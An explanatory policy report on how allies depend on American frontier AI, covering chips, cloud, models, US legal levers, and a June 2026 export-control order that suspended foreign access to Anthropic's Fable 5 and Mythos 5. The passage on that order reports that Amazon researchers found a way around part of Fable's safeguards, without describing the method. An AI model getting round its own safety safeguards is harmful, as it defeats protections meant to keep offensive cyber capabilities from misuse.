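# Allied dependence on American frontier AI, and whether allies can shape how it is governed

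## What does it mean to depend on American frontier AI?

Allied dependence on American frontier AI means that countries friendly to the United States rely on artificial intelligence that American companies build, own and operate. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, able to write software, summarise a medical consultation or search a bank's code for weaknesses. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of AI innovation. All three are American and answer to American law, so a US government decision can change what a doctor in London or an engineer in Osaka can do with AI.

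Most countries that depend on American frontier AI are middle powers, states with economic or technical strength that cannot match the United States or China in this field. Money explains much of the gap. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, puts the expected capital spending of five American technology companies at more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it for AI. Segal counts India and the Gulf states as middle powers, whereas Brookings concentrates on Europe, Japan and South Korea. In this report, "allies" means Britain, the members of the European Union, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and others in a similar position. India and the Gulf states have much the same problem but looser ties to Washington.

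### Hosted models and downloaded models

Developers train a model by running vast quantities of text and other data through specialised chips for weeks or months, while software adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. The finished numbers are called weights, which Chatham House, the London foreign-affairs institute, defines as the learned parameters that determine the model's behaviour. When a user sends a request, chips use the weights, which stay fixed, to compute an answer. Training and running a model both require compute, the processing power of chips in data centres. Only a handful of organisations can afford to train a frontier model, and they do so occasionally. Running one costs little per request but needs working chips every time.

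Most customers reach frontier models through hosted access, sending requests over the internet to servers that the developer or a cloud company controls. Customers never hold the model's weights, so the developer or cloud company can cut a customer off by refusing its requests. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Washington ordered the company in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company moved the same day to disable both for every customer.

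Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, explained in the *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (2026) that an open-weight model's core parameters can be run and adapted by others. A hospital that has downloaded such a model can keep using it whatever the developer or the developer's government later decides, because running it doesn't involve sending the developer requests that could be refused. The American or Chinese government could stop the next release but could not recall copies already in circulation. The hospital would still need chips to run the model, and its copy would not improve over time. Chatham House therefore regards foreign open models as a significantly better basis for middle powers than foreign proprietary ones, but still counts them as a form of dependence.

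Open-weight models also tend to be less capable than the best hosted ones. The frontier premium, the gap in usefulness between the best models and cheap or open-weight alternatives, varies with the task. It is probably small for drafting a clinic letter and large for finding an obscure flaw in payment software. Two institutions in the same city can therefore depend on the frontier to very different degrees.

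### The path of one request

Rachel Hilton, a consultant kidney specialist at Guy's and St Thomas' hospital trust in London, uses Microsoft's AI assistant, Dragon Copilot. Microsoft says it captures the conversation with a patient and drafts the notes and letters for the doctor to sign off. Several parties handle each letter before it returns to the doctor.

British rules govern the application. Microsoft reports that Dragon Copilot has Class 1 medical device certification and meets the NHS standard for clinical safety, and British data-protection law covers what the patient has said. The hospital decides whether to buy the product, and it has alternatives. Great Ormond Street Hospital's *Ambient voice technology AI scribe FAQs* describe one, TORTUS, from a British start-up.

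The application then needs a language model to turn the transcript into a letter. The application's maker chooses the model, and the model's developer sets the terms of use and decides when to change or retire it. If the model is American and hosted, US export-control law also applies, and it requires companies to get a government licence before supplying certain technologies to foreign countries or persons. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, warns that these duties can extend beyond people who log in to the developer's own website to requests that other companies' software sends automatically, and to "deemed exports", the supply of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States. A British hospital could therefore lose access to a model even if it had never signed a contract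 with the developer. Buying from a British start-up would not help if the start-up's product used the same model. The hospital would also have nowhere in Britain to appeal, as Information Matters' newsletter *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #3* pointed out after the June order.

The request then reaches the cloud, the rented computing on which the application runs. Dragon Copilot runs on Microsoft's own service, Azure. British and American law overlap here, which is easier to see with a bank's request than a hospital's. Since 13 July 2026 the Bank of England and two other regulators have overseen the British or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as "critical third parties". The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains that a failure at one of them could hit many financial firms at once.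 This oversight lets Britain press for reliable service, but not override an order from the US government to the parent company.

American law also reaches data that American companies store abroad. *Rogue AI is a wake-up call for UK digital sovereignty* argues that keeping data in Britain guarantees little if the company controlling it is subject to the CLOUD Act, a 2018 statute under which US authorities can require American providers to hand over data wherever they store it. Its author, Mark Boost, runs Civo, a competing cloud company, and has an interest in the conclusion, but his narrow legal point is correct.

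If the data centre is in Britain, British planning, energy and safety law apply to it, and its operator decides what to install. Chatham House counts domestic data centres as a partial gain in sovereignty, even when foreign firms build them. The gain is partial because authority over a building and its power supply gives a government little authority over the software inside.

The last dependence is on chips, which are most likely of American design. The US government decides whether selling them abroad requires a licence, and its rules also cover some chip-making equipment that foreign firms produce with American technology. Brookings gives the example of Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investors that is building models for robots from Japanese industrial know-how. Its planned computing cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia processors and so remain exposed to US jurisdiction. Installed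 processors keep working when new sales stop, so refusing a licence hinders the next year's expansion rather than disrupting services the same day, as refusing a clinic's requests to a model would.

A bank cannot send requests to some models at all. The governor of the Bank of England said on 29 May 2026 that British banks still could not use Anthropic's Mythos model to check their own defences, even though they wanted to and Anthropic was willing to share it on a trial basis, according to Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*.

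### Use, lock-in and pressure

People often use the word "dependence" without distinguishing between three conditions: using foreign technology, being unable to replace it quickly, and being open to pressure because of it.

Merely using American AI is ordinary trade. NHS England is giving a Microsoft AI assistant to 505,000 staff, according to Digital Health's *Microsoft launches ambient AI assistant to the NHS*. That figure measures how widely the health service uses the product, not how badly the service would fare without it. The United States also uses foreign technology heavily. Brookings lists lithography systems (the machines that print circuits on chips), optics, wafers and memory among what American firms need from Europe, Japan and South Korea.

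How hard it is to replace an AI model depends on what a customer must do to switch to the next best supplier. *Programmable Sovereignty*, a paper on AI dependence, argues that the cost of leaving an established set of AI systems is categorically higher than the cost of leaving a reserve currency. That comparison is hard to test, but the practical obstacles are familiar. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check their validation procedures, data-handling restrictions, promises to customers and sector rules before they move work to another model. A hospital would have to check again that the new model's drafts were clinically safe. The easiest replacement is often another American model, which shortens the outage but leaves the customer just as reliant on Washington.

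Pressure also requires a party that can withhold the technology and wants a concession. Not every restriction is a form of pressure. Bailey, whose banks were shut out by one, still accepted that some limits on access to models with offensive cyber capabilities are an important part of managing the risk. The party applying pressure doesn't have to be a government. Segal suggests that AI companies could themselves cut weaker states off from models or compute in a dispute over tax or regulation. Pressure can also work without anyone making a threat. *The case for Digital Sovereignty and the Digital Commons*, by the British campaign organisation Open Rights Group, argues that potential leverage alone makes it harder for a government to resist the United States in a trade or foreign-policy dispute. This effect is plausible but very hard to document, because it consists of things that ministers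 decide not to try.

### Unequal costs and central positions

The economist Albert Hirschman explained how such pressure works in his 1945 book *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*. Both sides gain from trade, and each would lose roughly what it gains if the trade stopped. The side that would lose less has power over the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cut-off would cost an ally £10 billion a year and the American side £1 billion. The ally would be better off making any concession that cost it less than £10 billion, and the United States would lose only a tenth as much as the ally by carrying out its threat. If the ally could withhold something in return that raised the American loss to £8 billion, it would be just as dependent as before, but the threat would be less believable because it would cost the United States more to carry out.

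*International Power*, a 2025 economics paper, turns this idea into a measure. For each pair of countries, it calculates the difference in how much each relies on imports from the other, giving more weight to goods whose buyers cannot easily switch suppliers. Hosted frontier AI would score high because allies buy a great deal of it from the United States, sell back little of the same kind, and have few close substitutes.

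Hirschman later thought his 1945 account too bleak. In *Beyond asymmetry*, Hirschman (1978) conceded that the book had described how unequal trade creates power but neglected the forces that might undo it. One such force is attention. The relationship matters far more to the dependent country than to the dominant one, so the dependent country may work harder to escape it than the dominant one works to maintain it.

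Hirschman wrote about pairs of trading countries. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, 2019) extends the argument to networks. Farrell and Newman observe that global networks for money and information tend to run through a few hubs, because businesses seek economies of scale and newcomers connect to whatever is already well connected. Even if no government planned this, a state with authority over a hub can exploit it in two ways. It can limit or penalise others' use of the hub, which they call the "chokepoint effect". It can also gather information from what passes through, which they call the "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few watchers can see everyone.

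Besides authority over a hub, a state needs domestic laws and institutions that let it give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman use this condition to explain why American power differed between two networks. In financial messaging, the United States and its European allies could, if they agreed, both monitor the network and cut other states off from it. On the internet, the United States could monitor without anyone's consent but had no institutions for cutting other states off.

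Hosted AI has turned out differently from the internet of 2019. Export-control law allowed Washington to exclude foreigners from a model without its allies' agreement. Hosted AI also makes surveillance possible. Anthropic requires Fable customers' data to be kept for 30 days so that it can detect attempts to get round the model's safeguards. This is far from government spying, but a government can demand the stored data.

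It is less clear whether the June 2026 directive was itself a case of weaponized interdependence. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the condition by its purpose of gaining a bargaining advantage over others. Anthropic understood the directive as a response to a suspected hole in Fable's safeguards, a motive that involves no demand on any ally. The directive proved that the chokepoint works, but not that Washington would use it to extract concessions.

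Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose earlier work on interdependence Farrell and Newman were answering, expected networks to develop several hubs and the inequalities between them to shrink as competitors filled the gaps. Chinese open-weight models, which Brookings describes as near the frontier and very cheap to obtain, are some evidence for that view. These models weaken the American position more if the frontier premium is small, because control of a hosted model is worth little when a free one does nearly everything it does.

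### Access and influence

Governments that worry about this dependence usually speak of AI sovereignty, which they define in different ways. *Locked in*, a November 2026 paper from the British think tank IPPR, defines it broadly as a country's ability to control and shape the technology it relies on. Controlling a technology is different from shaping it, and the two raise separate questions.

Dependence on American frontier AI raises the questions of whether allies can keep access to it and whether they can influence how American companies make and release it. Robert Trager of Oxford University raised the question of access with Parliament in July 2026, asking whether Britain can count on AI at all now that it is becoming a core national capability (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*). On influence, the British government's own science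 advisers warned in a letter that without urgent action the country would become a "high-value AI customer", with little say over the technology or its uses (Cyprus Mail, *UK urged to build domestic tech capabilities or lose AI sovereignty*, 2026).

An ally could have excellent access to American frontier AI but no say over safety testing or release dates, or it could have influence without access. Britain has already experienced something like the second situation. Its AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, helped to probe Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but the June directive still shut British users out.

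## Which parts of the supply chain does the United States control?

American companies design nearly all the leading AI chips, own most of the computing power built from them, run the largest clouds and make the best models. The big exception is manufacturing, where the American chip designers rely on TSMC's factories in Taiwan, Dutch lithography machines and mostly Korean memory. The measured American share at each layer depends on what is counted, and some widely quoted figures don't measure what readers tend to assume.

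### Chips and the data centres that hold them

Analysts usually measure AI computing capacity in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same theoretical computing power. On this measure, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes over 60% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025 to Nvidia, and much of the rest to Google and Amazon. Huawei, the most credible foreign designer, is far behind. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 23 million. Nvidia would then account for about 96% of the two companies' combined output. Including Google, Amazon and AMD would raise the American share, while including China's other designers would lower it.

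Software helps keep customers with Nvidia. Most developers tune their programs for CUDA, the free platform that runs code on Nvidia's chips, and moving to another chip means rewriting code and losing years of ready-made libraries. *Stack battles* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, attributes Nvidia's pricing power to this lock-in and puts its margins at 70% to 80%. Europe has no globally significant AI chip designer and nothing comparable to CUDA, so a European buyer who leaves Nvidia will probably buy from another American designer.

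Most of these chips are also in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records and Chinese production data to estimate in October 2026 that 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China. That leaves roughly 18% for all other countries, including the allies, India and the Gulf. Data centre counts are a poorer measure of computing power. Stanford HAI lists 5,427 data centres in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in Britain and 449 in China, but it warns that these numbers ignore size and computing capacity, so Britain's higher count does not mean it has more AI computing power than China.

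The American share of the world's AI computing power is almost the same when measured by who owns the chips instead of where they are. Amazon's chips in Frankfurt, for example, count as German by location but American by ownership. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. This figure is a minimum for the United States because it excludes other American owners, such as xAI and the cloud company CoreWeave. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone holds about a quarter of the world total, while all Chinese companies together own just over 5%. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips, which made up roughly a third of China's computing power by a separate Epoch estimate, but even a generous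 correction would leave China far behind.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware and get almost all their computing power from cloud companies. OpenAI relies mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly on Google and Amazon. The US government could therefore interrupt one of their models by issuing an order to either the developer or its cloud provider.

### Cloud

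Three American companies took 63% of what businesses worldwide spent on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* puts Amazon at 29%, Microsoft at 20% and Google at 13%. The same three companies hold 70% of the European market, according to Synergy's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). European providers more than tripled their revenue between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, and their share fell from 29% to 15%. The two largest, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, had 2% each.

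The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), which accompanied a proposed law on cloud and AI, found that the largest American providers' share of the European cloud market grew from around half to two-thirds between 2017 and 2021. It attributes part of their head start to American government contracts, beginning with a $600 million contract that the Central Intelligence Agency gave Amazon in 2013. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*, the Commission wants European providers to hold 30% of the market by 2035, which would still leave most of it to foreign companies.

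AI is reinforcing the pattern. In a June 2026 press release, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, the European Commission observed that customers now choose a cloud largely for its AI tools and partnerships. It took the preliminary view that Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, the largest and second-largest clouds in the EU, should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that places extra duties on dominant platforms. If the Commission confirms that view, the two companies will have six months to comply.

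An inquiry group at the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, found that Microsoft and AWS together took as much as 70% of British customers' cloud spending, according to National Technology News' *CMA finds Amazon and Microsoft harming competition in UK cloud market*. The final decision of 31 July 2025 in the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* recommended that the regulator consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let it impose binding rules on prices, licensing and technical compatibility.

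The CMA's board did not follow the recommendation. Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation* reports that on 31 March 2026 the board accepted non-binding commitments from the two companies on compatibility and on "egress fees", the charges for moving data out of a cloud, and said it would open a strategic-market-status investigation only into Microsoft's business software. The law firm Macfarlanes called this a surprise in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, and expected it to prompt questions about whether the regulator was under-using its new powers.

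Tougher remedies would have helped British customers with price and choice, but would have done less to make them independent of Washington, because a customer leaving Microsoft or Amazon would probably move to Google. Competition law can make it cheaper to switch between American clouds, but the US government would still have authority over them.

### Frontier models

The American share is hardest to express as a percentage at the model layer. Stanford HAI, using Epoch's list of "notable" models, counted 50 from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea and one each from Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong. The South Korean science ministry, in a later count cited by Brookings, found 59 American, 35 Chinese and eight Korean models for the same year. Both counts put the American share at somewhat more than half. Epoch's list understates the American lead at the frontier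 because it also includes models that are merely influential or highly cited. The strongest public models all come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Chinese developers give away many of their models, which lowers their revenue but not how much the models are used, so the gap in influence is probably narrower than the gap in revenue.

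AI models can also be developed in one country and owned by a company in another. Google bought DeepMind, the best-known British AI laboratory, in 2014 for around $500 million, according to Chatham House. DeepMind's London researchers work under British employment law, but an American company decides how to release their models.

### Whose law applies to a data centre

If Amazon runs a data centre in Bahrain for customers in several countries, Bahrain can tax it, inspect it and cut its power. Amazon decides which chips and software go into it and which customers to serve, and the United States can give Amazon orders. Location still matters for physical safety. In 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) describes these as the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure.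 But moving the same servers to a safer country would not change Amazon's legal duties in the United States.

One of those duties, under the CLOUD Act, is to hand over data stored abroad. Microsoft had contested a warrant for emails stored in Dublin, and in 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that such warrants did not extend abroad. Congress changed the rule in 2018, and it now covers any data in the "possession, custody, or control" of a provider under US jurisdiction. Investigators still need a warrant, subpoena or court order, and the provider can contest it, but a court can forbid the provider to tell the customer. A European provider with substantial business in the United States may also fall under US jurisdiction.

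Encryption offers partial protection. If the customer alone holds the key, the provider can hand over only scrambled text. This works well for stored archives but poorly for hosted AI, because the provider's chips usually have to process a request in readable form to answer it.

American providers do not deny that US law can compel them to hand over customers' data. On 10 June 2025, Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. A senator asked whether he could guarantee that data on French citizens would never go to the US authorities without France's agreement. Carniaux said he could not, but added that it had never happened and that Microsoft resisted requests it considered unfounded. Amazon and Google are subject to the same law, so they could not give that guarantee either.

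Since October 2022, an agreement between Britain and the United States under the act has let investigators in each country send orders directly to providers in the other. The EU had no such agreement when Carniaux testified, so a provider could face an American order to disclose data and a European rule against disclosing it. The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission proposed in June 2026, includes criteria to help public bodies judge whether a cloud service is sufficiently protected from foreign control, according to Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026).

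The CLOUD Act is a law about obtaining data. It gives no one the power to switch off a service, so the US government needs other means to do that.

### Cutting a service off

The US government needs no special legal power to cut off a service it supplies itself. After President Trump and President Zelensky quarrelled in the Oval Office on 28 February 2025, the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine and then, on 5 March, stopped sharing intelligence. Two days later the satellite company Maxar confirmed that the US government had suspended Ukrainian accounts on a portal it used to share commercial images it had paid for. Ukraine had no contract to enforce or tribunal to appeal to. On 11 March it agreed to an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States announced the same day that intelligence and aid would resume. American officials had openly linked the pause to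 Ukraine's willingness to negotiate, so this was a much clearer case of pressure than the June 2026 order against Anthropic.

The government can require a private supplier to obtain a licence for a product, and supplying it without one is then an offence. In 2025 the Commerce Department imposed this requirement on Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and later reversed the decision. A licence requirement stops physical goods at the next shipment, but it can cut off access to a hosted model the same day. The supplier can apply for a licence or ask the Department to reconsider, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from most ordinary court review. The foreign customer is not a party to them. Allies may face such rules as well as China. Brookings expects that Washington might threaten licence conditions on advanced chips, or stricter end-use terms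 in cloud contracts, to discourage middle powers from building a joint alternative.

Sanctions target named people and organisations. When the Treasury lists someone, American companies must generally stop serving them immediately, unless the Treasury allows time to wind down. A listed person can petition for removal or sue in an American court, but either may take months or years. Others who share a system with that person have to work out what the company will do.

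Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, became the test case when Trump imposed sanctions on him in February 2025 over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but acknowledged that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of its sanctioned official. The accounts differ over whether Microsoft disconnected him or the court did so to protect its wider service. In both, an official in the Netherlands lost his email because of a decision in Washington. The second possibility is hardly more comforting for European governments, because it implies that a customer may remove its own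 staff to avoid a larger cut-off.

Companies can also act on their own judgment. In the most famous example, Elon Musk refused an urgent Ukrainian request in 2022 to extend Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, near Crimea as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet. Starlink had never been active there, though the Ukrainians had thought it was. The incident is often misreported, and Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk originally said that he had ordered engineers to switch the service off, which Isaacson later corrected. Gupta follows the corrected version and points out that Ukraine had no standing to compel Musk. The correction matters because a customer may have a claim for breach of contract if a company stops its service, but not if the company refuses to extend it. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered an actual shutdown around Kherson during Ukraine's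 counter-offensive in autumn 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

A company's decision and a government's can be hard to tell apart. In 2026 the imaging company Planet Labs announced that it would indefinitely withhold pictures of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone, at the White House's request. It promised to release images case by case, for urgent needs or when it judged that publishing them was in the public interest. Compliance was formally voluntary, but American satellite operators need a federal licence to take pictures of the Earth, so refusing would have carried risks. Journalists, aid agencies and allied governments that relied on the images could ask for an exception, but there was no government order for them to challenge.

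American suppliers have somewhat better protection against the US government than foreign customers do. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued and won a preliminary injunction in California, although an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation while a parallel case continued. Gupta argues that a foreign military customer would have had no comparable protection. This is slightly overstated, because foreigners can sue American companies for breach of contract. But supply contracts commonly excuse a company that is obeying the law, and damages paid years later would not undo a failed operation.

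### Holding a service back

Some methods leave a customer connected but worse off than other customers. The simplest is staged release, in which a developer gives a new model to selected users first. Staged release left British banks still without Mythos in May 2026. It takes effect on launch day and lasts as long as the developer or its government chooses. Excluded customers have no legal remedy, because nobody has a right to a product the seller has not yet offered them.

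The American armed forces are likely to get frontier AI first. On 2 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and AWS, to put it on classified networks. Gupta also cites reports that Anthropic's rules for classified military use will differ from those for its ordinary products. An allied force could then be planning operations alongside Americans who have tools it cannot buy.

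When computing power is scarce, suppliers can also raise prices or choose which customers to supply first. Gupta writes that geopolitics as well as commerce shaped which countries received early shipments of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in late 2025. The claim is plausible, though it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a customer was favoured for political reasons or had placed a larger or earlier order. Late chip deliveries cause harm over months, as data centres open late and local developers train smaller models. Customers of hosted AI can be affected within hours if a provider limits how many requests each may send. Paying in advance for reserved capacity protects customers against ordinary shortages but not against a government order.

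The slowest method is to withdraw updates. Software already installed keeps running, but its security flaws go unrepaired and it gradually stops working with newer systems. Buyers of non-American technology have long faced the same kind of dependence. France, for example, withheld the source code of the Rafale fighter jets it sold to India, so India needs French permission to make substantial changes, including fitting its own weapons. Buyers can negotiate for maintenance rights or for a third party to hold a copy of the code, if they have enough bargaining power when they sign.

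Hosted models allow a less visible version, which Gupta calls a "soft kill switch". A provider could slow its answers, make them less accurate or replace the best model with an older one, and then deny doing so deliberately. Gupta's example is a delay of 200 milliseconds in a targeting system during combat. Few armed forces would route such an urgent decision through a distant commercial server, and there is no public evidence that Washington has ever ordered such degradation against an ally. The more realistic worry is that customers could not prove why a service had got worse. A hospital or ministry could send the same test questions every week and notice a decline, but it could not tell from the results whether the provider was obeying an order, saving money or releasing a poor update.

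## What happened when Washington cut off foreign access in June 2026?

Claude Fable 5 stopped working for customers on the evening of 12 June 2026 because the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from Fable and its sister model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic announced the order within hours. Washington had kept nuclear and encryption technology from its allies in earlier decades. This was the first time it had used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier AI model, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm's briefing for businesses. The Department lifted the controls 18 days later, although some foreign users had to wait longer for access.

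Press reports often confuse the models involved. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released Mythos 5, which the order named, on 9 June. Mythos 5.1 is a later model that Anthropic was offering only to American organisations in September, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Both HSF Kramer and City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* date Mythos 5 to April, so a reader could conclude that foreign companies had been using the restricted model for two months, when for nearly all of that time they had been using Mythos Preview.

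### Mythos before the order

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so they could fix flaws in their own systems before attackers found them. The first users were a few dozen security firms and large technology companies, along with the US government. By June the scheme had reached health, communications, power and water organisations in more than 15 countries, according to a company statement quoted in The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* puts the number of organisations at about 150 and lists France, Germany, Italy, Japan, India, Australia and South Korea among the countries.

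The EU had to negotiate for access for weeks. Anthropic offered it in early June but had to withdraw the offer days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Even before Washington's order, a private company was deciding which allied institutions could use the best available tool for cyber defence.

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that invited developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. An earlier version reportedly asked for 90 days, until companies lobbied against it. Participation was voluntary, and the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing or clearance. Anthropic gave officials early access to its new model, Fable. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government tested Fable before the launch and approved its release (The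 Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, which has strong safeguards that block most cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

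### The letter of 12 June

Three days later, government officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable from the market voluntarily. Amazon researchers had found a way around part of the model's safeguards, and Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, was among those who alerted the administration, according to Exame's *No G7, Amodei e Hassabis pedem coalizão liderada pelos EUA* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, resisted the request, according to a Politico report cited in Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

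Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time, and HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. According to the Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic would need a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

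The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available to foreigners throughout. Customers therefore lost only the capabilities that the two models had beyond the older ones, which mattered most to security teams.

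### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter. Most export controls are published rules that apply to everyone who sells a listed product, but an is-informed letter privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The Department has often sent such letters to American makers of chips and chip-making equipment to stop sales to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, written three days after the order, describes such letters as familiar but the breadth of this one as unprecedented. Lutnick's letter covered every foreigner, whereas the usual letter concerns a named buyer or a small group.

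Lutnick cited two powers, according to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Department had never used this power before. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick applied it to customers in Britain and Japan as well, and Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. The government presumably reasoned that people who use a model over the internet can hide their identity and location.

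Both powers apply to exports, re-exports and transfers. They also cover deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States, so an Indian engineer in San Francisco could lose access to a model she had helped to build.

The government's case is weakest on whether hosted access is an export at all. A customer in Leeds who sends Fable a question receives an answer but never the weights. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Department had said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Department authority over remote access and would hardly be necessary if the Department already had it. A January 2025 rule on AI exports,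 which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, had covered weights rather than the models themselves.

Loveless, an export lawyer, makes the best case for the order in the commentary *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and a frontier model has both civilian and military uses. If officials believed that foreigners could unlock dangerous abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical details later. This is a good argument for giving the Department such a power, but a weaker argument that the Department already had it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes two lawyers, Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, who argue that Congress and the Department designed the existing rules for single transfers of fixed information between known parties. A hosted model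 produces new outputs without limit for users who may be anonymous.

Legion, a legal-technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access to Fable, asked a court to set the order aside, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers. Lutnick lifted the controls less than a week after the legal press reported the lawsuit, before anyone had settled whether hosted access counts as an export.

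### How dangerous was Fable?

The government said it cut off foreign access because it feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Lutnick cited that risk in his letter but described no evidence for it, and Anthropic at first received evidence only orally.

Anthropic replied that the finding was minor and that publicly available models could do the same thing. It objected to recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users over a narrow flaw, arguing that no developer can make safeguards perfect and that the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process with clear rules and a technical basis.

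Anthropic had tested its claim by the end of the month. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws that Fable had found according to Amazon's report. If so, Chinese intelligence officers would have gained nothing from this particular weakness that they could not get at home. Anthropic was testing its own product, but it also says that testers from the Commerce Department's AI centre judged both the original and the improved safeguards extremely strong. Officials could still reasonably have worried that other people would find worse weaknesses in the safeguards than Amazon had.

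More than 80 security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on 14 June supporting Anthropic's position. They feared that the order would take useful tools away from defenders. Several commentators objected mainly to the procedure. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the order the mandatory clearance that Trump had ruled out ten days before, with even less process than the voluntary scheme. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises a similar argument by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who argues that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal standard for using it.

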